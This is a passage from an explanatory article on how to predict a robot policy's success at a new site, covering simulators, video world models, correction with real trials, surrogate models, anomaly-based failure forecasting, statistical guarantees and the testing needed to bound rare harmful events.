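When Jain and colleagues first ran existing policies in the reconstructed scenes, the images were not good enough, and the scores agreed too poorly with hardware results to rank the policies. They fixed this by giving every policy a little extra training on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes, mixed with nine times as much real data. This adapts the policies to simulated images without teaching them the test tasks. But the simulated score then belongs to a slightly different policy, so a maker who ships the original is relying on the two behaving alike.

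Jain and colleagues also tested whether the images or the physics caused the disagreement. They gave one policy real camera images but made the real arm follow the simulated arm's movements, and its performance didn't drop. When they gave it simulated images and real arm movements, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. They conclude that the images are the main problem. However, the real hand was touching real objects in the first experiment, so the result rules out only the simulated arm's movements as a cause. In the second, they judged success inside the simulator, so some of the 25% drop could come from simulated contact and friction.

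### World models

A world model is a neural network that has learned from video, instead of using equations of motion, what a robot's cameras tend to show after given actions. The tester starts with one real picture of the scene. The policy chooses movements based on that picture, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movements.

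Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such a system at Google DeepMind from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it generates matching video from the current image and a series of planned robot poses. It generates four camera views together as one tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent.

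A world model can show cloth or liquids without anyone writing equations for them. It also makes scenes easy to change. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add a soft toy or a kitchen brush to the starting picture, and the world model continued from there. They could also try scenes too dangerous to set up with a person. In one simulation, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand beside the block. They then repeated the scene on hardware with props and saw the same behaviour. Finding failures this way doesn't depend on the simulator giving accurate success rates, because a hardware test can confirm each failure.

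A world model generates video that looks likely but may not show what would really happen. In one of the Veo videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Contact with small objects was a particular problem. The videos also lasted only eight seconds, while the dishwasher claim allows ten minutes, 75 times as long. Errors can build up more in a longer video, because each new image depends on the ones the model has already generated.

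World models can also be biased towards success. Most robot recordings show demonstrations that worked, so a model may learn that a cup rises whenever a gripper closes near it. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this bias in a model called HF-WM. They altered recorded actions, for example by making the gripper reopen after a grasp, and had the model generate several possible videos for each altered sequence. The training rewarded videos that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. In the model's videos, a released cup hung in the air before this training and fell afterwards.

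Tu and colleagues measured how closely the generated videos followed the robot's actions by having another network infer the actions from each video and calculating the error. OSCAR, the earlier model with the lowest error, scored 0.45 on successful runs and 0.71 on failed ones, while HF-WM scored 0.33 and 0.34. But the failure training had no real videos of the altered actions to learn from, and another AI model judged what was plausible. A generated video could therefore look plausible and still show the wrong outcome, such as a cup falling to the left when it would really have fallen to the right.

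### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on hardware. Let $R_i$ be the hardware score of policy $i$, $P_i$ its simulated score, and $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ the averages over all $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(P_i-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}}.$$

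It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The other common measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(P_i<P_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference on hardware between it and any policy it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these differences over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means the ranking is right, and swapping two policies that are nearly equal on hardware raises the MMRV only slightly.

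Neither measure tells a buyer how often the robot will succeed. In a constructed example, three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% on hardware. Both sets of scores differ from their averages by +10, 0 and −10 points, so

$$r=\frac{100+0+100}{\sqrt{200}\,\sqrt{200}}=1.$$

The ranking is also perfect, so the MMRV is 0. But every prediction is 40 percentage points too high, so a buyer who expected the best policy to fail in one of ten attempts would see it fail in five.

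A simulator can have a perfect correlation even if it often gets individual trials wrong. Suppose that a share $a$ of the trials that succeed on hardware also succeed in simulation, and that a share $b$ of those that fail on hardware succeed in simulation. A policy with a true success rate $s$ then has an expected simulated rate of

$$P=as+b(1-s)=b+(a-b)s.$$

This is a straight line, so if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every policy and $a$ is larger than $b$, the correlation is 1. For example, with $a=60\%$ and $b=5\%$, policies that really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time would score 49%, 38% and 27% in simulation. The ranking is correct even though the simulator counts two in five real successes as failures.

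Correlation also depends on which policies are in the comparison. Here is another constructed example:

| Policy | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 55% |
| D | 5% | 5% |

For A, B and C alone, the correlation is −0.5, and the policy that scores highest in the simulator is the worst of the three on hardware. Adding D, a very poor policy, raises the correlation to 0.96. That figure would badly mislead a buyer choosing between A, B and C, because it shows only that the simulator separates D from the other three.

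A report on a simulator should therefore also give the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between simulated and hardware scores. In the three-policy example, this error is 40 points.

### How closely simulators have matched hardware

SIMPLER (2024) was the first prominent attempt to predict the results of real manipulation policies this way. Engineers modelled the scene by hand, tuned its lighting and textures, and pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot. Badithela and colleagues say its rankings of vision-language-action models match those on hardware. But according to Jain and colleagues, its scores do not correlate strongly with hardware results for more recent general-purpose policies. It also can't test most of these policies, because they use a wrist camera, and the pasted photograph doesn't change as the camera moves.

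Four newer studies report better agreement, although they don't all measure the same thing:

| System | What the researchers compared | Hardware evidence | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS, December 2025 | Several policies within each scene | Six scenes, 20 trials per policy in each | 0.90 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Veo, December 2025 | One policy under different conditions | Part of more than 1,600 trials with eight policies | 0.86 |
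| X2Real, September 2026 | One policy on different tasks | Eight tasks | 0.74 for success, 0.84 for progress |
| HF-WM, October 2026 | Six policies | 90 sessions per policy | 0.983 |

Jain and colleagues name four policies but list training settings for five versions, so the number of hardware trials was either 480 or 600. They compared scores for partial progress rather than success rates. PolaRiS predicted the hardware results much better than two alternatives. On LIBERO, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although they ranged from poor to good on hardware. Ctrl-World, an open-source world model, often generated unrealistic events when the robot touched something, and its mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of errors in ranking the policies, was 0.22.

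Four or five policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation, which treats the policies as a random sample from a larger group, gives a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.9 from five policies. The agreement in all six scenes makes it less likely that PolaRiS matched the real results on one task by chance, but every result came from the same few policies. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena scores, though Jain and colleagues caution that RoboArena includes soft objects and complex contact that the PolaRiS scenes leave out.

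The Veo study used eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. In familiar conditions, the system ranked the versions accurately. For the strongest version, it also correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation of 0.86 comes from these predictions, for which the MMRV was 0.06. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to work on next.

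But the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, in both familiar and changed conditions. A buyer who relied on them might reject a robot that was good enough. The system also had trouble telling the versions apart when they handled unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

X2Real reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results for a single policy on eight tasks. This is evidence that the simulator can predict which tasks are hard for that policy, but not that it can distinguish good policies from bad ones. On five fairly easy tasks, the correlation was 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress. The other three tasks needed precision, and the policy succeeded at them much less often in simulation than on hardware. It put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. When the simulated robot misplaced the glasses, their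 legs could fold, and the policy then failed to recover.

A policy can behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries in the run that the *X2Real Technical Report* shows and struggled in nearly every other run too. With a tighter time limit, the two success rates could have been much further apart.

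HF-WM has the most impressive figures. Tu and colleagues took six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard and compared their real and generated outcomes in the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 runs. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each run had succeeded. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The MMRV was 0.002, entirely because of a predicted tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one session. With only six policies, the 95% interval for the correlation between predicted and real success rates runs from about 0.84 to 0.998, but the small absolute error is more useful to a buyer.

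It is also smaller than the difference you would expect between two sets of real trials. If a policy succeeded half the time, its success rates in two independent sets of 90 sessions would differ by about 6 points on average. HF-WM could do better because it started from the same scenes as the real sessions and received the sequence of actions for each one. Tu and colleagues appear to have taken these actions from the real runs, so the policy was not responding to the generated images.

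Predicting whether a run succeeded from its recorded actions is much easier than predicting a test that has not happened yet, because the actions contain clues about the result. For example, a robot that drops a cup and reaches down for it again moves differently from one that carries the cup to the shelf. To get the actions for a new kitchen, somebody would have to run the robot there, and could then watch whether it succeeded. A more useful test would let the policy react to the generated images, as in the Veo study, and compare the predicted success rates with hardware results collected afterwards.

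A world model can also predict the overall success rate with little error and still be wrong about individual sessions. If HF-WM predicted failure in ten sessions that succeeded and success in ten that failed, its predicted success rate would be exactly right. The errors might not cancel out in a kitchen where the policy fails more often.

### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

A tester can measure a simulator's error with a few hardware trials and subtract it. SureSim, the method that Badithela and colleagues propose, does this in a way that also gives a valid confidence interval:

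1. Draw a large number of test conditions at random from those the claim covers. Each one might specify an object, its position and the lighting.
2. Build a simulated copy of every condition and run the policy in it.
3. Pick a few of the conditions at random, set them up on hardware and run the policy there too.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction.
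5. Add the correction to the average simulated score over all the conditions.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the result.

If there are $M$ conditions in total and $n$ of them have a hardware trial, with simulated scores $f_i$ and real scores $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pairs}}(y_i-f_i).$$

The estimate adds the policy's mean simulated score to the mean difference between its real and simulated scores. The simulated scores cancel on average, leaving the policy's mean real score, however bad the simulator is.

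In a constructed example, a policy succeeds in 750 of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester repeats 50 of them on hardware:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 30 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 11 |

In these 50 pairs, the policy succeeded 38 times in simulation and 31 times on hardware, so the correction is −7/50, or −14 points. The corrected estimate is 75 − 14 = 61%, with a margin of error of about 11 points by the usual approximation. The hardware trials alone give 62%, with a margin of about 13 points. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 72 hardware trials to reduce the margin to 11 points.

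The gain depends on how well simulation and hardware agree in individual trials. With unlimited simulation, the only uncertainty left is in the correction. If real and simulated scores both have variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation from trial to trial is $c$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y-f)=2\sigma^2(1-c).$$

The variance of a real score alone is $\sigma^2$, so simulation improves the estimate only if $c$ is above 0.5, and makes it worse if $c$ is below 0.5. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still have a low $c$, because it can get each policy's overall success rate right while failing in different trials from the real robot. The high correlations in the previous table therefore don't show that a simulator will reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

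Badithela and colleagues also offer a cautious version for testers who don't know whether their simulator is good enough. It calculates one interval with simulation and another from hardware alone, allowing a 3.75% chance of error for the first and 1.25% for the second. Both intervals are then correct at once in at least 95% of tests, so the tester can use whichever limits are tighter.

The guarantee requires that scores lie within known limits, that the conditions are independent random draws from those the claim covers, and that the tester chooses the hardware trials at random among them. It does not require an accurate simulator or a particular distribution of scores. If the tester picks the easy scenes for hardware, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. If all the conditions come from one laboratory, the interval is guaranteed to be valid only for that laboratory.

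In experiments with one policy trained for a single task and a version of π0 trained for several, SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to get a similarly precise estimate. A plan for 40 trials would shrink to about 30 or 32. Badithela and colleagues also give an example in which the sim-to-real gap was too large for simulation to help. Saving eight to ten trials is worthwhile for a laboratory that already has a simulator, but it would hardly justify building one. Running more simulated trials can't increase the saving much, because the correction still depends on the few hardware trials.

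### Trusting a simulator where nobody has checked it

Researchers can check a simulator only where they have results from real robots, but testers need it most where they have none. A tester who uses the simulator for a new site assumes that its errors there will be similar to its errors at the sites already checked. This assumption needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that the robot will work at the new site, because both are claims of generalisation.

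The number of places matters more than the number of trials here too. Suppose that researchers check a simulator in six randomly chosen kitchens and measure its error in each one almost exactly. The errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 points (invented figures). If errors across kitchens follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the error in a seventh kitchen is

$$\pm\,2.57\times 8\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac16}\approx\pm 22 \text{ points}.$$

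If the simulated success rate were 80%, the real one could then be anywhere from 58% to 100%. A million more simulated trials in the seventh kitchen would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the simulator's error there.

Simulators have been checked against real robots in far fewer settings than they can generate. X2Real has 44 tasks but compares only eight with hardware, all in copies of one green-screen booth. PolaRiS can reconstruct any room that someone films, but the evidence for it comes from six scenes with rigid objects. A simulator's video of a new kitchen may look perfect even if the simulated drawer slides far more easily than the real one.

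Agreement may not carry over to new policies either. SIMPLER's rankings held for the policies of its time but were less reliable for later ones. A newer policy may depend on a detail that earlier ones ignored, such as the shadow under a cup, which did not previously need to be simulated accurately. The extra training in PolaRiS adds another uncertainty. Jain and colleagues found strong agreement after about 1,000 training steps and weaker agreement when training went on too long. They could detect this by comparing with hardware scores, but a tester at a new site without those scores would have to assume that the same number of steps still works.

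Developers could test these assumptions by publishing simulated predictions for new sites before anybody runs the robot there. They would then report the error at each site, including those where the prediction was badly wrong, and repeat the test whenever the policy changes substantially. An average correlation across sites would not be enough, because the owner of a new site, such as a kitchen, needs to know how large the error can be at a single site.

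## Predicting success at a particular new site

Someone deciding whether a robot will work in a particular kitchen needs a forecast for that kitchen, which an average over other kitchens doesn't give. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the site and the robot that will work there, including the light, the table height, the objects and the position of each camera.
2. Compare every item with the conditions in the robot's test records.
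3. Forecast the success rate, with an interval wide enough to allow for differences between sites.
4. Run a short test at the site.
5. Update the forecast with the results.

The ASTM forms are a good start for the description, which should also identify the individual robot, not just the model. To forecast success at the site, the tester could reweight measured success rates by how often each combination of conditions occurs there, as with the tidying robot. But that requires a success rate for every combination, and testers have usually tried only a few.

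### Estimating success in untested conditions

A surrogate model fills in the missing rates. The tester fits this statistical model to the results of past trials, and it then predicts a robot's score from task factors such as table height and camera position.

One common type, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. It measures the similarity of two sets of conditions, $x$ and $x'$, with a formula such as

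$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores that the tester expects before any trials. The length $\ell_i$ sets how quickly the similarity fades as factor $i$ changes, and a computer estimates it from the results.

In a constructed example, a tester expects a success rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and $\ell$ is 5 cm for table height. Many trials at a 75 cm table then give a rate of 50%. The model makes these forecasts:

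| Table height | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cm | 50% | 0 points |
| 77 cm | 53% | 10 points |
| 80 cm | 63% | 19 points |
| 90 cm | 70% | 20 points |

The trials have no effect on the forecast for a 90 cm table, so it goes back to the tester's initial guess. This is sensible, and the large standard deviation shows the buyer that the forecast is uncertain. But the standard deviation does not account for factors that the surrogate leaves out. A surrogate that includes only table height gives the same forecast and standard deviation for a 77 cm table in a bright kitchen as for one in a dark kitchen.

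### Choosing the next trial

A surrogate can also help the tester choose which trial to run next. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* tried this with π0 on a UR5e arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0 for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, used three table heights an inch apart, and put the external camera in three places. They ran every combination the arm could reach, 2,331 trials in all, at about a minute each.

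With all the results recorded, the researchers could replay different ways of testing and see how quickly each one approached the results of the full set of trials. Each active replay started with 30 random trials, and the surrogate then selected the rest, up to a total of 100.

The best combination used four neural networks, trained on the same results from different random starting points, and a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). If network $e$ predicts success with probability $p_e$, the value of a trial is

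$$\text{BALD}=H\left(\frac14\sum_{e=1}^{4}p_e\right)-\frac14\sum_{e=1}^{4}H(p_e).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose all four networks predict 50% for one set of conditions. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the trial is worth nothing. The networks agree that the result is a toss-up, and one more toss would teach the tester little. If two networks predict 95% and two predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but the trial is worth 0.71 bits because it will show which pair is closer to the truth. (The study's networks predicted scores for partial progress, but the principle is the same.)

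Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. On a measure that also takes into account how realistic the predicted uncertainty is, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. If each trial takes a minute, 20 to 40 fewer trials saves less than an hour. The replays also left out the time needed to move the camera or change the table height between trials, which could cancel the saving if active testing often requires a different set-up.

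A tester who uses this method shouldn't report the plain success rate of the chosen trials, because the rule for choosing them favours conditions where the result is hard to predict. The right figure is the average of the surrogate's forecasts for each condition, weighted by how common that condition is at the site.

The surrogates also predicted average scores well for a table height, a camera position and object positions that were missing from π0's training demonstrations. The study shows this in plots, without error figures. These predictions are weaker evidence about new sites than they seem, because the surrogates had results from some trials in the new conditions. The new table height was also halfway between the two in training, and the room and lighting stayed the same. A stronger test would fit a surrogate to results from nine kitchens and use it to predict results in a tenth.

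Of the three factors, table height affected π0 least, but the new height was only an inch from the familiar ones. In another study, a change in table height cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

### Forecasting failure from altered photographs

That study, by Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find such weaknesses without running the robot in the changed conditions. Their method has four steps:

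1. An image editor alters photographs from the start of ordinary trials, for example by adding a person beside the table. It makes four versions of each, and another AI model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy processes the altered photograph, and the software records the list of numbers that the policy's neural network uses to represent the scene.
3. The software measures how far these numbers are from those for the most similar training photographs. If the distance is above a threshold, it flags the photograph as an anomaly.
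4. The predicted success rate is the share of photographs that it does not flag.

The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. For a policy that ordinarily succeeds 65% of the time, the software flags 35% of ordinary photographs. If it then flags 90% of the photographs with a changed table height, the predicted success rate is 10%. The failure rate may not rise by the same amount as the share of flagged photographs, so the researchers had to check the predictions on a robot.

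Majumdar and colleagues predicted the success rates of two grasping policies under twelve changes to the environment, including coloured light, coloured backgrounds, extra objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They then ran at least 20 trials of each policy under each change, more than 500 in total. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success much more than having a person nearby.

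With 20 trials per condition, chance alone would make a perfect forecast appear wrong by up to about 9 points on average. The forecasts for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as this experiment could show. The 19-point error is too large to count as roughly within the noise, although the paper describes both errors that way.

The robot's own cameras can photograph the actual kitchen, so a buyer may not need an image editor. When the researchers ran the anomaly detector on real photographs from the changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. They had only about 20 real photographs per condition, compared with 100 altered ones, so more photographs might help. At this level of accuracy, a buyer can use the method to detect serious trouble before installing the robot, but not to distinguish a site where the robot will succeed 80% of the time from one where it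 will succeed 65% of the time.

The method also can't account for anything that the first photograph doesn't show, so two pans that look the same get the same forecast even if one is heavier. The image editor doesn't change the shadows when it changes the light, and because it edits each camera's picture separately, an added object may not match between the two views.

### Guarantees for environments like the tested ones

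Other methods give a limit that holds with a stated probability. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived one for robots that practise in $N$ example environments. Before seeing the examples, the designers choose a probability distribution $P_0$ over possible policies. Training turns it into another distribution, $P$, from which the robot draws its policy. If $F$ is the average failure rate in new environments and $\hat F$ the rate in the examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

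$$F\le\hat F+\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policies from the designers' starting point. A larger divergence means a greater risk that the policies fit only the example environments, so the allowance for failure is larger. Using more environments reduces the allowance. With $\delta$ at 1% and a hypothetical divergence of 2, the allowance is 22 percentage points for 100 environments and 7 for 1,000. Repeating trials in the same environments doesn't reduce it, because $N$ counts environments.

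Majumdar and colleagues used a tighter version of this formula to calculate their guarantees:

| Task | Example environments | Guaranteed average success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

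In the simulated tasks, the new environments came from the same source as the examples. For instance, one program placed the obstacles for both. The drone flew in a real netted area, but all its example environments were simulated, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those flights. Twenty flights are also too few to check the guarantee closely.

The paper also extends the guarantee to new environments that differ from the examples by a limited amount. In its demonstration, obstacles in the new environments tended to be larger than those in the examples. With 5,000 examples, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was 91.8%. Without allowing for larger obstacles, the guaranteed rate was 93%, but it covered only environments like the examples.

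To use this extension, somebody has to know how different the new environments can be. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had chosen both distributions of obstacle sizes. With $p(x)$ as the mix of conditions in the examples and $q(x)$ as the mix in use, the difference is

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This quantity is infinite if the new site has even one condition that never occurs in the examples. A quarter of the attempts in the tidying robot's home combined dim light with new objects, but none of the laboratory attempts did, so the extension gives no guarantee for that home.

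In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) test the robot at the new site itself, so they do not need to know how far the site differs from training. Their method calculates a lower limit on the success rate from a fixed number of trials there, using as few trials as possible for the chosen confidence and precision. They tried it on a policy trained from demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, and the lower limit at 95% confidence was 3.5%. When the other objects were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50, and the limit was 64%. A user who needed a success rate of 60% could accept the robot in the second setting but not in the first.

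The researchers had expected red objects to cause trouble, but effects like this are often hard to predict. When they changed the colours in five simulated tasks, the change seriously hurt performance in two and did little harm in the other three.

The limit is valid only if the trials are independent and the mix of conditions doesn't change between them. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough have succeeded, and against testing while the light changes at sunset. A family that mostly uses the robot in the evening should therefore test it in the evening, because fifty trials at midday give a limit that applies only to midday conditions.

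### How convenient test sites break the guarantee

To apply results from earlier sites to a new one, the tester has to assume that all the sites come from the same distribution. Choosing test sites at random from the maker's future customers would justify this assumption, but makers often test wherever they can easily get permission.

Suppose that a robot succeeds 90% of the time in modern kitchens and 50% in older ones, and that customers have equal numbers of each. The true average is then 70%. The maker tests the robot in the homes of 20 employees, 18 of whom have modern kitchens. Even if the maker measures the rate in each home exactly, the average is 86%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 92%. With 200 employees' homes in the same proportions, the interval narrows to 84% to 88%, but the estimate is still 16 points too high.

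If the maker recorded each kitchen's type, it can give the two groups equal weight and recover the 70%. In the smaller test, though, the figure for older kitchens would depend on just two homes. If the maker didn't record the type, it can't detect the problem from the results. The maker should therefore report how it found the sites, and how many owners refused or had homes it thought unsuitable.

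### A local test with ten trials

A local test replaces some of these assumptions with evidence from the site. The tester should fix the number of trials and the success criterion in advance, use the household's own dishes and wording, and leave the kitchen as it usually is. It also helps to have a person try the task by controlling the robot remotely, because if a skilled operator can't open a drawer with this robot, a better policy may not help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people each did 20 trials per task as a reference.

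At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials show only that the robot's success rate at the new site is at least 74%, and showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row. The tester can learn more from a short test by combining its results with those from earlier sites.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Beta($a$, $b$) has a mean of $a/(a+b)$. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, it becomes Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), so the new forecast is

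$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The initial forecast carries as much weight as $a+b$ trials. In a constructed example, the forecast based on earlier sites is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 80%. The robot then succeeds in five of ten trials in the new kitchen. The updated forecast is Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 65% and a 95% range of 43% to 84%.

Beta(0.8, 0.2) also has a mean of 80%, but it counts for only one trial. The same local test lowers the mean to about 53%, with a range of roughly 25% to 80%. The choice between these two starting points could change the decision of a household that needs a success rate of at least 60%. The chance that the kitchen meets this requirement is about 69% with the stronger starting point and about 32% with the weaker one.

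The right strength depends on how alike the earlier sites were. If success rates vary from site to site according to a Beta distribution, the correlation $\rho$ between trials at the same site is $1/(a+b+1)$, which gives these results:

| Initial forecast | $\rho$ | Standard deviation between sites | Forecast after 5 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.09 | 12 points | 65% |
| Beta(3.2, 0.8) | 0.20 | 18 points | 59% |
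| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.50 | 28 points | 53% |

Beta(8, 2) suits a robot that has succeeded 70% to 90% of the time at most sites. Beta(0.8, 0.2) suits one that nearly always works in most homes and hardly ever works in a few. For the second robot, the first trial is already informative, because a single failure lowers the forecast from 80% to 40%. With Beta(8, 2), the same failure lowers it only to 73%.

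If the robot has worked at only one site, with a success rate of 80%, all three rows fit the evidence equally well. Counting the trials from that site as if they had taken place in the new kitchen would give almost no weight to the trials that did take place there. After 160 successes in 200 trials at the first site, the initial forecast would be Beta(160, 40), and five successes in ten trials in the new kitchen would lower the expected success rate only from 80% to 79%.

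The tester can also start with no opinion about the success rate. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, uses Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. Five successes in ten then give 50%. This is a fair way to report one test on its own, but a forecast made this way ignores whatever the earlier sites showed. If there were few earlier sites, the tester can calculate the forecast with both a strong and a weak starting point. If the two forecasts lead to different decisions, the kitchen needs more trials.

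### Signs that should stop a forecast

All these formulas produce a number for any site, however unusual, so the tester has to decide when to ignore it. One reason to ignore it is that the site has unfamiliar objects, since a success rate for mugs and plates does not predict the success rate for wine glasses, even if the kitchen is otherwise ordinary. Another reason is a changed camera, and someone can knock a camera even after a successful local test.

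The third reason is a factor that never varied in the tests. If every test took place on a level floor, no statistical method can determine from the results how much a slope matters. The tester should look for such factors in the site description before calculating anything.

Testers can't reliably predict a robot's success rate at a new site by subtracting a standard amount from its test result, because the size of the drop varies and they don't know it in advance. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports success rates for three simulated tasks inside and outside the training conditions. Outside those conditions, success fell from 89% to 57% for sorting, from 60% to 36% for stacking, and from 40% to 29% for pushing an object into place, which are drops of 32, 24 and 11 percentage points.

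A forecast based on tests where nothing disturbs the scene also doesn't account for people moving things while the robot works. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark that changes the scene partway through a task, Cosmos Policy's score fell by about 5 to 36 points, depending on the kind of change.

A forecast is also no longer valid once the maker retrains the policy. In the active-testing study, training π0 on extra demonstrations raised its average score but lowered its score in a few conditions.

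In these cases, the tester can sometimes bring the site back within the tested conditions, for instance by returning the camera to its old position or keeping the wine glasses out of the robot's reach. Otherwise, the tester should discard the forecast and run enough local trials to judge the robot on those alone.

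## Rare failures that cause harm

Ten trials in a kitchen can show that a robot drops too many plates, but not whether it will injure someone once in ten years, which would matter more to most households.

### Failing a task and hurting someone

Testers need to count harmful events separately from failures, because a robot can fail a task without hurting anybody, for example by stopping halfway to the dishwasher with a plate in its gripper. It can also injure someone and still pass the test. If the success criterion doesn't cover injuries, a robot that loads every dish but shuts the door on a child's fingers is recorded as a success.

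If a robot succeeds with probability $s$, and $h_S$ and $h_F$ are the chances that a successful and a failed attempt injure someone, the chance of an injury per attempt is

$$h = s\,h_S + (1-s)\,h_F.$$

In a hypothetical example, a robot succeeds 95% of the time and injures someone in one of every million successes and one of every 10,000 failures. It therefore causes about six injuries per million attempts. Raising the success rate to 99% reduces the number of injuries to about two. Keeping the success rate at 95% but making every failure harmless reduces the number to about one.

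How to make a failure harmless depends on the robot's body. A wheeled robot can often stop, but a safety engineer told Mint that a two-legged robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). The German company Neura says its humanoid tries to regain its balance when a joint stops responding and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

### How many clean hours a claim needs

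Suppose that harmful events happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful event in 100,000 hours, a tester needs about 300,000 hours of operation without any. That would take 34 years with one robot running day and night, or just over a year with a hundred robots working eight hours a day.

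A robot with a true rate of one event per million hours, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one event in 300,000 hours. A test plan that allows one event needs about 474,000 hours. As with success rates, the tester has to choose the plan in advance, because switching to the longer one after an event raises the chance of passing a robot with a true rate of one event per 100,000 hours from 5% to about 7.6%.

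The test hours also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will be used. If people are within its reach for only a tenth of a 300,000-hour test, it could have hit someone in only 30,000 of those hours. Hours from a few homes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, for the same reason that repeated trials in one kitchen are.

A rate of one harmful event per 100,000 hours may still be too high. At that rate, a million robots that each worked two hours a day would cause 7,300 harmful events a year. At one event per 10 million hours they would cause 73, but showing that robots meet that rate takes 30 million hours of testing without a harmful event.

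### Why testing can't establish very low rates

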